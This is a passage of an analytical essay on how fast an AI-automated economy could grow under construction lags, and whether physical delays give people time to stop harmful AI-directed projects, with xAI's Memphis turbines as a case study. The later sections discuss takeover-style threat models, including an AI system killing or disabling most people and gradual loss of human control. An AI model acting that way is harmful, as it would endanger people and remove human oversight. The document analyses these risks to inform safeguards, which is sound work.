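|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 |

In an economy growing this fast, construction would account for 20% of output instead of today's 5%, and machinery for 17% instead of 1%.

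The result does not depend much on the country. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data, free labour and current working hours. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54.

Growth in Binder's full model is more sensitive to the cost of automation than Binder sometimes suggests. In a shorter article from August, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the full model, the same increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, although the economy would still double in a year and a half.

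### How a delay slows growth

None of these rates includes a construction lag. Its effect is easiest to see in an economy with only one kind of capital. Let r be the growth rate without delays, and suppose that output takes T years to become working capital. The capital that starts work today, K'(t), then comes from what the economy produced T years ago:

K'(t) = r × K(t − T)

If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, its capital T years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gT). Substituting this gives

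g = r × e^(−gT)

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes trial and error. For r = 0.8 and T = 1, g is 0.49. At that rate, the economy a year ago was 61% as large as it is now, so the new capital arriving today is 61% of what today's economy could produce. Growth is therefore 61% of 0.8, or 0.49.

| Construction lag (years) | Growth rate if r = 0.8 | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate if r = 1.6 | Doubling time (months) |
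|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.60 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 14 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 17 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 22 | 0.54 | 15 |

Without a construction lag, doubling the productivity of capital doubles the economy's growth rate. With a two-year lag, it raises the growth rate by only 44%, from 0.38 to 0.54 a year. A more productive economy expands more while a factory is being built, so the factory is smaller relative to the economy when it opens. In general, with a lag of T years, a 1% rise in capital productivity r raises the growth rate g by 1 ÷ (1 + gT) per cent, and this gain shrinks as growth speeds up.

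Very fast growth therefore requires very short construction lags. To double every six months with a three-month lag, capital would have to produce about twice its own value each year. It would have to produce 5.5 times its value with a one-year lag, and 22 times with a two-year lag.

Construction delays slow growth in a self-reproducing economy because each factory makes parts for the next ones, so when one is late, they are late too. Cloud companies, by contrast, pay for data centres with money from the rest of the economy, which keeps coming even if a building opens late. This is why, as described earlier, a delay that affects every data centre project equally leaves the growth rate unchanged.

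### Binder's results with construction lags

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same principle but allows the lag for structures, such as buildings and power lines, to differ from the lag for equipment. The growth rates below assume that plants run day and night except during maintenance.

| Lag for structures | No lag for equipment | Six-month lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
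| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

With a one-year lag for structures alone, the economy grows at 0.60 a year and doubles in 14 months. With a two-year lag, it grows at 0.49 a year and doubles in 17 months. The slowdown is milder than in the simple equation because structures are only about half of the capital. When both lags are six months, Binder's growth rate of 0.58 is almost the same as the equation's 0.59.

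The two-year lag in the bottom row corresponds to a typical construction time of four years, longer than the two years or more that a Western factory needs. Builders pour the foundations at the start and fit the last pipes just before the end, so materials sit unused for about half the construction period on average. Even with this lag, output would double every year and a half. If Binder's other assumptions hold, construction times like today's would not prevent growth many times faster than any economy has achieved.

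Halving the construction time understates the lag for some plants. Commissioning and ramp-up come after builders have spent nearly all the money, so those months should be added to the lag in full, and for gas turbines and chip plants they can total more than a year. Binder also counts Tesla's Shanghai car factory as six months of construction, when it took eight to nine. Correcting this lengthens the lag from three months to a little over four, but lowers the growth rate only from 0.73 to about 0.71.

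Consumption could slow growth more than construction does. Binder's main estimate starts from a growth rate of 0.79 per year. Costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures lower it to 0.59. It falls to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years, once people consume as much as a standard economic model of saving predicts. Binder thinks people might save more than the model predicts, because a country that reinvested everything would be twice as productive after two years as an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

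### Faster production methods

Binder has since dropped the assumption that factories keep their 2017 methods, and now puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months. These estimates are still based on existing or older technology.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only people need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. More comes from methods that use less machinery and more labour, which would be cheap once robots supplied it. A steel mill from 1947 might employ ten times as many workers as a modern one but use less capital per tonne. Binder finds that several industries would do best to go back to such methods.

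Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a tiny share of all equipment for most of its life, so durability is worth little. Binder discussed this case for disposable infrastructure with Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought podcast interview. It is uncertain how much cheaper machines could become, because Binder relied on an AI model's engineering estimates for each type of equipment.

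Construction lags matter more at these rates. An economy that grows at 1.5 a year with a six-month lag would, by the simple equation, grow at 1.08 with a one-year lag and 0.73 with a two-year lag, so its growth rate would fall by about half. The growth rate of the slower economy in the earlier table falls by only a little over a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Binder's range of 1 to 2 depends on AI removing all permit delays and building everything about as fast as the fastest projects so far. If lags stayed as they are, much of the gain from better methods would disappear.

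Construction delays would also reduce the acceleration in growth that Forethought expects. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper with experience, and estimate that the growth rate will double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If capital grows at a rate of 0.49 a year with a one-year construction lag, halving its cost would raise that rate by 54%, compared with 100% if there were no lag. The increase would be larger if experience also shortened construction.

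Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, and Davidson returns to the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill. Their evidence is that fruit flies, which have brains and can move around, double their numbers in days under good conditions. No economy of buildings and power stations could grow that fast. Even to double every month with a six-month construction lag, capital would have to produce more than 500 times its own value a year. Such growth would need tiny machines that take hours or days to make, and nobody has built any that can reproduce themselves.

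### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast, so Binder also modelled the transition, using a simpler version of the model with 71 industries. In this version, a planner with perfect foresight decides what to build, and consumption never falls below today's level. The transition starts when robots and AI can already do every job.

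Binder uses utility output, mostly electricity, to track the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Utilities take longest to double because they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital.

| Share of output available for investment | Years to the first doubling, no lag | With a six-month lag | With a one-year lag |
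|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| At most 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| At most 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The second doubling is much faster because by then the economy has the factories it needs to build more factories. With half of output available for investment and a six-month lag, it takes another 2.3 years.

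Construction lags delay the first doubling more than consumption does. A six-month lag adds 1.7 years when investment has no limit, while capping investment at half of output, which leaves the rest for consumption, adds only a few months. The planner has to build machine tools first, then the factories that use them, then the power plants, and each step adds another lag.

In the model, the economy also produces about 20 million robots by the fourth year. Binder finds this figure broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates, but it is optimistic given the shortage of precision gearboxes.

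### Whether the model can ignore queues and permits

Binder counts the time it takes to make and build things but leaves out the time customers wait in a manufacturer's queue. For example, Binder models a power transformer as about three months of factory work, although its buyer may wait more than two years. The version of the model with faster methods also leaves out permit times.

A model of an economy that has been growing steadily for a while can reasonably leave out queues. The lag in the equation is the time between using up steel, concrete and labour and getting something back. While a customer who has paid a deposit waits for a turbine, nobody has cast the blades yet, so the materials are still free for other uses. The number of turbines the factories can make limits growth, and the model already includes the factories, so adding the queue would count the same shortage twice.

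It is less reasonable during the first few years. A queue forms when customers want more of something than its makers can supply, and a model with only 71 industries hides many such shortages. The model groups gas turbines with farm tractors, and transformers with refrigerators, so its planner can meet a shortage of turbines with capacity that really makes tractors. A tractor plant cannot cast single-crystal turbine blades, and a new foundry would first have to be built and staffed with trained robots. Binder doubts that advanced chips would hold up growth for long, but accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

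A permit application, like a place in a queue, ties up almost no steel or concrete, so a developer who knows that approval takes two years can apply two years early. But in an economy that doubles every year, developers would have to apply for four times as many factories as they are currently opening, and officials would have to process twice as many applications each year as the year before. The first projects would still have to wait unless someone applied before the robots were ready.

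A rough correction uses the table's one-year column, which corresponds to two years of construction, and adds the 14 months that permits and design take for an American chip plant. The first doubling of energy output would then take seven to eight years instead of four to five. Investors who expected automation could shorten this by preparing sites and ordering equipment in advance. Later doublings would still be faster, so today's queues and permits mostly postpone rapid growth.

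### Missing workers, materials and land

Full automation may leave some jobs that only people can do. Binder argues that this would not stop growth for long, because people who lost their jobs to automation could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, that would take five years, during which engineers could probably automate the rest.

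The argument works if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If the remaining task were repairing lithography machines, which few people know how to do, output of advanced chips could grow only as fast as those people could train others. A single missing part can also limit output in this way.

Raw materials would slow growth only slightly, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and copper is the bulk metal in shortest supply. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. In an economy five times as large, miners would need roughly twice as much equipment per tonne. But mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, even without substitutes. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and transformers, although the transformers would be about 30% larger.

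A fully automated economy would run short of oil as it grew. The world has about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil left. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and growing it fivefold would use more than remains. At the costs expected for 2030, and before accounting for construction delays, an economy that switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year, and one that switched to nuclear power at 0.50. The solar figure is too high for an economy that runs at night, as Binder concedes, because four hours of storage does not last until morning. The nuclear figure leaves out the years it takes to build a plant.

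Land is a more distant limit. By Binder's figures, efficient solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 330 times as much energy as people use today, enough for energy use to double eight times. After five doublings, panels would already cover a tenth of the land, much of which now has farms, forests or houses on it. A shortage of suitable sites and willing sellers would therefore slow construction long before panels covered all the land.

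### Who would want so much growth

Demand could support repeated doublings of output, even though people do not need twice as many cars every year. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth could continue because companies compete for markets and governments compete for military power, with no obvious limit on how many drones a government would want.

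But many people who would want more goods could not pay for them, especially if they had lost their jobs to robots. For growth to benefit them, governments would have to redistribute income or the machines' owners would have to give some away. Binder's growth rates do not depend on such transfers, since the owners could keep reinvesting without selling anything to the public.

The model assumes a planner who never worries that demand will collapse. Turbine makers are expanding slowly despite full order books, and owners of robot factories might be just as cautious at first. Binder instead expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction crews. A robot that pays for itself in weeks would be a better investment than a turbine foundry.

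Slow adoption could also delay growth. Binder grants this but calls a delay of a few years a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting when the economy will have grown tenfold, but not for predicting how much the physical world can change in the first five years after such AI exists.

### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview on an online forum in September 2026, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is correct for the calculations, which assume full automation, because an input-output table cannot show whether robots will become good enough for it. Binder partly accepts the point in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting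 that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

Binder argues separately that full automation will happen. An AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could probably operate a robot too. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, when they began using them to handle radioactive material, which suggests that robots mainly lack a good enough controller. The low success rates of today's humanoids fit this view, but so far the hardware also wears out too quickly for years of continuous factory work.

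Even if full automation were possible, governments might not allow it. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighbouring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If both countries agreed to hold back, they would also have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

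This argument is strongest once many countries can make their own robots and chips, which few could do in the early years. Advanced chips depend on ASML and TSMC, and a handful of companies train the leading AI models. A government that wanted to automate against the wishes of the United States and its allies would have to do without much of this equipment or build its own, which would probably take many years. During that time, a few governments acting together could slow growth a great deal.

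## Whether physical delays leave time to correct mistakes

If people discover halfway through construction that a factory will be dangerous, they can still cancel it. The hope that lead times will protect people from the mistakes of AI-directed institutions rests on four premises:

1. The harm requires new physical capital, such as a factory, a power plant or a data centre.
2. Outsiders can see the construction.
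3. They can notice the danger, decide what to do and stop the project before it is complete.
4. They remain able and willing to do so.

### Subtracting the time people need

The time a delay leaves for correction is a simple subtraction:

time for correction = lead time − time to notice, decide and stop

Suppose people need four months to notice a harmful project, nine months to decide on a response through hearings, votes or court cases, and three months to carry it out. That makes 16 months. If the project takes 24 months to build, they can stop it eight months before it is finished. If it takes only eight months to build, it will have been running for eight months by the time they stop it.

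With the same 16 months, the construction times found so far give very different results:

| Project | Time to build (months) | Time for correction (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Refit of an American car factory | 6–10 | None |
| New factory in China | 10–12 | None |
| Data centre that already has power | 12–18 | 0–2 |
| New factory in most Western countries | 24 or more | 8 or more |
| Chip plant, to full output | 36–60 | 20–44 |

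When AI shortens construction, it shortens the time available to correct mistakes by the same amount. If better planning cuts the 24-month project by a third, to 16 months, the eight months to spare after a 16-month response are gone. If AI also speeds up the response, and both times halve to 12 and eight months, four spare months remain.

Long queues for equipment add time to correct mistakes only if outsiders can see who is in the queue. For example, a power plant might have a lead time of 60 months, with the developer waiting 42 months for turbines before construction begins. If nobody outside the company knows about the order, people start to notice only when construction begins, with 18 months to go. If a correction takes 16 months, they then have two months to spare instead of 44.

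The deadline for correcting a mistake is when its harm becomes hard to undo, which is not always when construction finishes. A data centre can open its first hall long before its last, so harm may start early. Mistakes can also still be corrected after a plant is finished if its owner or a court can switch it off.

A slow response allows more harm when the economy grows faster. If the number of harmful factories grows at the same rate as the economy, an economy that doubles every year will have 2.5 times as many of them after 16 months as at the start. If it doubles every six months, it will have more than six times as many.

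### Harms that need no construction

Existing data centres can run many copies of a capable AI model, and an institution that wanted to break into computer networks, defraud people or flood an election with propaganda could start with those. Factories already make millions of drones a year, so a government that wanted AI to police its citizens from the air would not have to wait for a new factory. An institution could also hire people to carry out an AI model's instructions, as workers do in the society that Cotra and Lee discuss.

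AI systems may also become much more capable without new hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI:

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and toolmakers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% |
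| Chip production | Building and running chip plants | Years to build new plants | About 80% |

The last column gives the chance that each loop, on its own, would cause progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the work. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

The software loop matters most for correcting mistakes because it runs on chips that companies already own. A three-month delay is much shorter than the 16 months in the example, and some improvements, such as fine-tuning an existing model, take even less time. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. In one of its scenarios, the software loop runs quickly at first but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. Further progress would then have to wait for better chips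 and new plants.

Physical delays therefore protect people only from dangers that better software on existing chips could not create. The five years it takes to build a new chip plant could help a great deal, but not if a thousandfold gain in software is enough for an AI system to do great damage. Nobody knows whether it is enough, and since Forethought puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at about even, it would be unwise to assume either way.

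### What outsiders can see

Large construction projects are hard to hide. SemiAnalysis followed the New Jersey data centre in satellite images and could see crews installing chillers. Heat also shows whether machines are running. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre were in use. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that thermal images showed more than 30 operating without permits.

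But somebody has to track construction, and even professionals miss things. Sightline and SemiAnalysis both sell data on how much is being built, yet their figures differed widely, so a town council or a small ministry will probably notice much less.

Documents can give earlier warning than pictures, because applications for air permits or grid connections often come before any construction. Turbine makers publish the size of their order books but usually don't list the customers, and a buyer can order through a subsidiary. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, local officials had negotiated with xAI behind closed doors for months before the public heard of the project. The centre is a non-profit whose lawyers represent opponents of xAI's turbines, so its account is one-sided, but its timeline is unusually detailed.

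It is easier to see a building from above than to tell what it is for. A plant that makes military robots may look like one that makes washing machines. A data centre that runs a hospital's records may look the same as one that trains a dangerous model, and its owner can switch between the two uses without changing the building. When a company converts a car factory, satellite images may show little more than extra lorries.

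An AI program that read every new permit application and compared satellite images each week might cut the time observers need to notice from four months to a few days. In the example, though, people would still need 12 months to decide and stop, so an eight-month project would finish first.

### Stopping data centres

Residents have blocked or delayed many data centres. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks local opposition, counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The trend seems to have continued. *Data center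 cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter.

Most of these projects have probably been delayed rather than cancelled. Data Center Watch's earlier count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that over two years opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. If the blocked share was also 28% in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion out of $130 billion. Sightline's low count of cancellations also suggests that most projects are only delayed.

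Blocking a site does not necessarily reduce computing power, because many developers have other sites in reserve and may move the project to another county if one refuses it.

The protests show that people can stop construction, but they are weak evidence that people would stop the dangerous projects. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. These are good reasons to oppose a building, but they have little to do with what the AI inside it will do. Residents might block a noisy data centre that runs weather forecasts and not oppose a quiet one in the desert that trains a dangerous model.

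State legislatures could act on many projects at once. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first such ban. A moratorium would save much of the time spent on decisions, because officials would no longer have to argue over each new project.

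### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

The turbines at xAI's first data centre in Memphis are a good test of whether regulators can keep up with a fast builder. These dates come mainly from the Southern Environmental Law Center:

| Date | xAI | Opponents and officials |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Announces the data centre and soon begins installing turbines | |
| August 2024 | Has nearly 20 turbines on site | Lawyers find no permits and ask the county to act |
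| January 2025 | Applies for a permit for 15 turbines | |
| April 2025 | Has 35 turbines on site | Hundreds of people attend a hearing on the permit |
| June 2025 | | The civil rights group NAACP gives notice that it will sue |
| July 2025 | Receives its permit | The county approves 15 turbines |

The data centre took only 122 days to build, so it had been running for months when xAI applied for the permit. The county approved the turbines about 13 months after xAI began to install them.

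Opponents noticed the turbines quickly, and the lawyers asked the county for the permit records on August 1, 2024, less than two months after the announcement. Later that month the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) wrote that the turbines could produce about 100 MW, enough for around 50,000 homes, and that xAI needed a permit for at least the four largest before installing them. Most of the delay came afterwards. Eleven months passed between the records request and the county's decision, almost three times as long as xAI had needed for the whole data centre.

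The county health department held that temporary turbines needed no permit, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). More time would not have helped while the people who could act saw nothing to correct. The federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits, about a year and a half after xAI started using them.

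The pressure had some effect. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI removed all its unpermitted turbines after the NAACP's notice, although a critic told WREG, a local television station, that satellite images still showed 24 turbines when the county approved 15. The Tri-State Defender reports that the approved turbines were to have equipment that removes much of the smog-causing nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. Opponents had wanted the county to shut down xAI's turbines and fine the company, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

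### The second plant, across the state line

In July 2025, two weeks after the county's decision, an affiliate of xAI bought an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply the company's second data centre. The experience in Memphis did not speed up the response in Southaven, partly because a different state was now responsible. That month, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers would need no permit if each stayed less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

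According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI installed turbines between August and December. The public first learned of them in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued in April, after the 60-day wait the law requires. By then the plant had at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW. By mid-May it had 57, according to Gizmodo.

Officials can decide quickly when they want to. xAI applied in January 2026 to run 41 turbines at the site. Nobody spoke in favour of the plant at a three-hour public hearing, but Mississippi approved the permit in March, after 55 days.

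On October 30, 2026, about 14 months after the first turbines arrived, a federal judge ruled that they were not exempt as mobile equipment and refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The ruling did not shut down the turbines. The NAACP had asked in May for an order to stop them while the case was under way, but the Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026) still listed this as only a request in late October. The court had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

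Penalties might deter the next company, but they look small beside the billions of dollars an early start can be worth. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year, which a company would at least have to consider before taking the risk.

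xAI's use of trailer-mounted turbines as a shortcut counts against the idea that delay protects people, but it isn't typical. A company that needs a new chip plant has no similar shortcut.

### Commitments made years ahead

Long lead times can also make mistakes harder to correct, because developers have to commit before they know much about the project. Chevron's plant in Texas is an example. In January 2025 Chevron (2025) announced that it had secured the seven turbines under a slot reservation. It signed the contract with Microsoft 17 months later, in June 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas*. The company's own announcements therefore confirm a shorter gap than the reported two years, although Chevron may have made the reservation some time before it announced it.

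The formal decision to build the plant comes later still. World Oil's *Chevron signs 20-year Microsoft power deal for West Texas AI project* reports that the final investment decision is expected at the end of 2026 and the first electricity in 2028. In March 2025, Chevron's chief executive expected turbine deliveries to begin in 2026, S&P Global reported. On that schedule, the first turbines would arrive in the same year as the decision.

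The later people discover a problem with a plant under construction, the worse it has to be to justify stopping, because more money has been spent that can't be recovered. Suppose a plant costs $2.4 billion and is worth $2 billion to society after subtracting the harm it does. Building it would lose $400 million, so nobody should start. But if people discover the harm only after the owner has spent $1 billion that can't be recovered, finishing the plant costs another $1.4 billion and still yields the full $2 billion, so finishing is the better choice even after counting the harm.

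While turbines are scarce, ordering them commits a developer to a project less than this example suggests, because a developer who cancels can probably sell its place in the queue. The sale makes cancelling cheaper, but the turbines will then go to someone else's project.

A finished plant also has more people with a reason to defend it, such as workers, customers and tax collectors. In June 2026 the federal government defended xAI's plant in Southaven by asking the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that shutting off the power would threaten national security because xAI's models support military operations. According to Latitude Media, the government objected to any delay in developing those models. It also pointed out that Mississippi, which is responsible for permits, had decided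 that no permit was necessary (ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* quotes the department's statement).

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* notes that the United States had never intervened in a citizens' lawsuit against a private company to argue for dismissal. The judge rejected the government's request on October 19, but four months had passed since it was made. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from another group of lawyers for the plaintiffs, quotes the order as finding no plausible reading of the law that would let the government end such a suit on its own. The argument about military operations would also have been much weaker in July 2025, when the site was a disused power station and no model depended on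 it.

Remedies have lead times too. If a city comes to rely on a power plant that turns out to be harmful, it may have to keep the plant running until a replacement is ready. If the replacement takes three years, the correction takes three years, no matter how quickly people decide. Repairing damage can also be slow. A large transformer that fails after a bad decision by an AI system takes about two and a half years to replace through the normal queue. Faster manufacturing would shorten the time needed both to build harmful projects and to make repairs.

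### A gradual loss of influence

Some mistakes don't begin with a visible event like the start of construction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. It argues that companies, governments and cultures have mostly served human interests, partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that reason weakens.

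Each decision to hand work to AI can look sensible. A bank lets an AI system decide on loans because it makes fewer errors than the staff, and a ministry lets one draft regulations because the drafts are ready in an hour. Any bank or ministry that refuses falls behind those that don't. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employ many people can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to change course, even though nobody intended this.

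Construction delays would slow parts of this process. An economy without human workers needs robots, and factories cannot make hundreds of millions of them in a few years. But a bank that replaces its loan officers needs only computing power, and much of a government's work is also desk work. People could lose much of their influence over decisions while still doing most of the manual work.

The subtraction is also misleading here. It leaves more than 18 years for correction if the process takes 20, but people may need most of those years to notice the problem, since no single step is alarming, and stopping becomes harder as the process continues. After ten years without loan officers, a bank has few people left who know how to judge a loan. Voters whose taxes the government no longer needs may find that it no longer listens to them. The first premise to fail is that people remain able and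 willing to act. Extra months are useful only if people use them, for example to pass laws or keep human staff trained.

One can object that people have already noticed. The number of groups opposing data centres more than doubled in three months, and job losses are usually much more visible than power bills. Governments also pay pensions to people whose work they no longer need. But pensioners can vote, and they won that right when states depended on people much more than an automated state would. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives rather than measurements, and it is hard to say how strong the effect would be.

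### Why delay may still protect people

The best argument for physical delay is that an AI system cannot get rid of people while it depends on them. Its chips fail, its power plants need repairs, and people make the spare parts. Until robots can run the whole supply chain, an AI system that killed or disabled most people would soon shut itself down. Lead times therefore matter even if the AI could do damage without building anything, since it would have to build a great deal to keep running afterward. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, the robots that factories could make by the end of 2030 would do the work of less than 1% of the world's workers.

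This protects people best against an AI system that acts alone. It protects them less against one with human helpers, since an army or a company can keep the power plants running for it. A small group with loyal technicians might not need everyone else's cooperation.

Physical projects, unlike software updates, also depend on many organisations that could refuse to take part. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also required better chips, companies in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have influence. ASML could stop delivering lithography machines to a company it considered dangerous, or the Dutch government could order it to.

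Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, construction is only one of several things that slow AI down, and society will have many chances to learn from small accidents before large ones happen. This is plausible for hospitals and nuclear plants, which regulators watch closely. But the turbines in Memphis show how little such limits can slow a company that is in a hurry and has the support of officials.

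People can also learn to respond faster. Data Center Watch thinks communities now have a standard set of methods for opposing data centres, so a town no longer has to work out its response from scratch. If the time to decide fell from nine months to three, the total in the example would fall from 16 months to ten. A data centre that takes 12 months to build would then leave two months for correction instead of none.

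### Keeping delays on purpose

If delays give people time to correct mistakes, governments could decide to keep them, or even add to them. However, adding six months to every project would hold up all the harmless ones and still leave too little time to stop the fast ones. It would lengthen the time for correction on a 24-month factory from eight months to 14. The eight-month project would then take 14 months, which is two months less than people need to stop it.

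One harm from physical delays is extra carbon emissions. A one-gigawatt solar farm produces roughly 2.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If it opens a year late and coal plants supply that electricity instead, they emit about two million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

For housing, the loss from delay is easy to overlook because the homes are eventually built. If a city that finishes 10,000 homes a year adds a year to each project, its builders soon finish 10,000 a year again, but the city always has 10,000 fewer homes than it would have had. In slow American cities, permitting may add nine to 13 months to a 20-unit apartment building, which means its units lose a combined 15 to 22 years of occupancy.

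In medicine, people can die during the delay. If a new drug would prevent 20,000 deaths a year and its factory opens six months late, 10,000 more people die. A general delay would also hold up things that make society safer, such as vaccine plants and spare transformers.

Other measures would gain time without delaying projects. For example, governments could require the few manufacturers of large gas turbines and advanced lithography machines to report who has ordered what. If this cut the time to notice from four months to one, there would be three more months for correction in every project that depends on such equipment. Manufacturers would object to revealing their customers, but they could report to a regulator in confidence.

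Authorities could also halt construction first and then take the nine months that people in the example need to decide. If a court or regulator could order a temporary halt within a month of noticing a problem, construction would stop after five months, when even the eight-month project would be three months from completion. The nine months of hearings would take place while the site stood idle. But harmless projects would also stand idle for months whenever a regulator was wrong or a competitor made a false complaint. Limiting these halts to the largest data centres, chip plants and robot factories would spare most housing, energy and medical projects.

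If a project needs approval before construction, people can decide whether to allow it no matter how quickly it could be built. Many countries already require such approval for power plants and factories. The requirement works only if officials enforce it. xAI operated dozens of turbines while officials in two states maintained that the rules did not apply. A strict country may also lose the project to a lenient one, as opponents of the Memphis turbines found when xAI installed the next ones in Mississippi.
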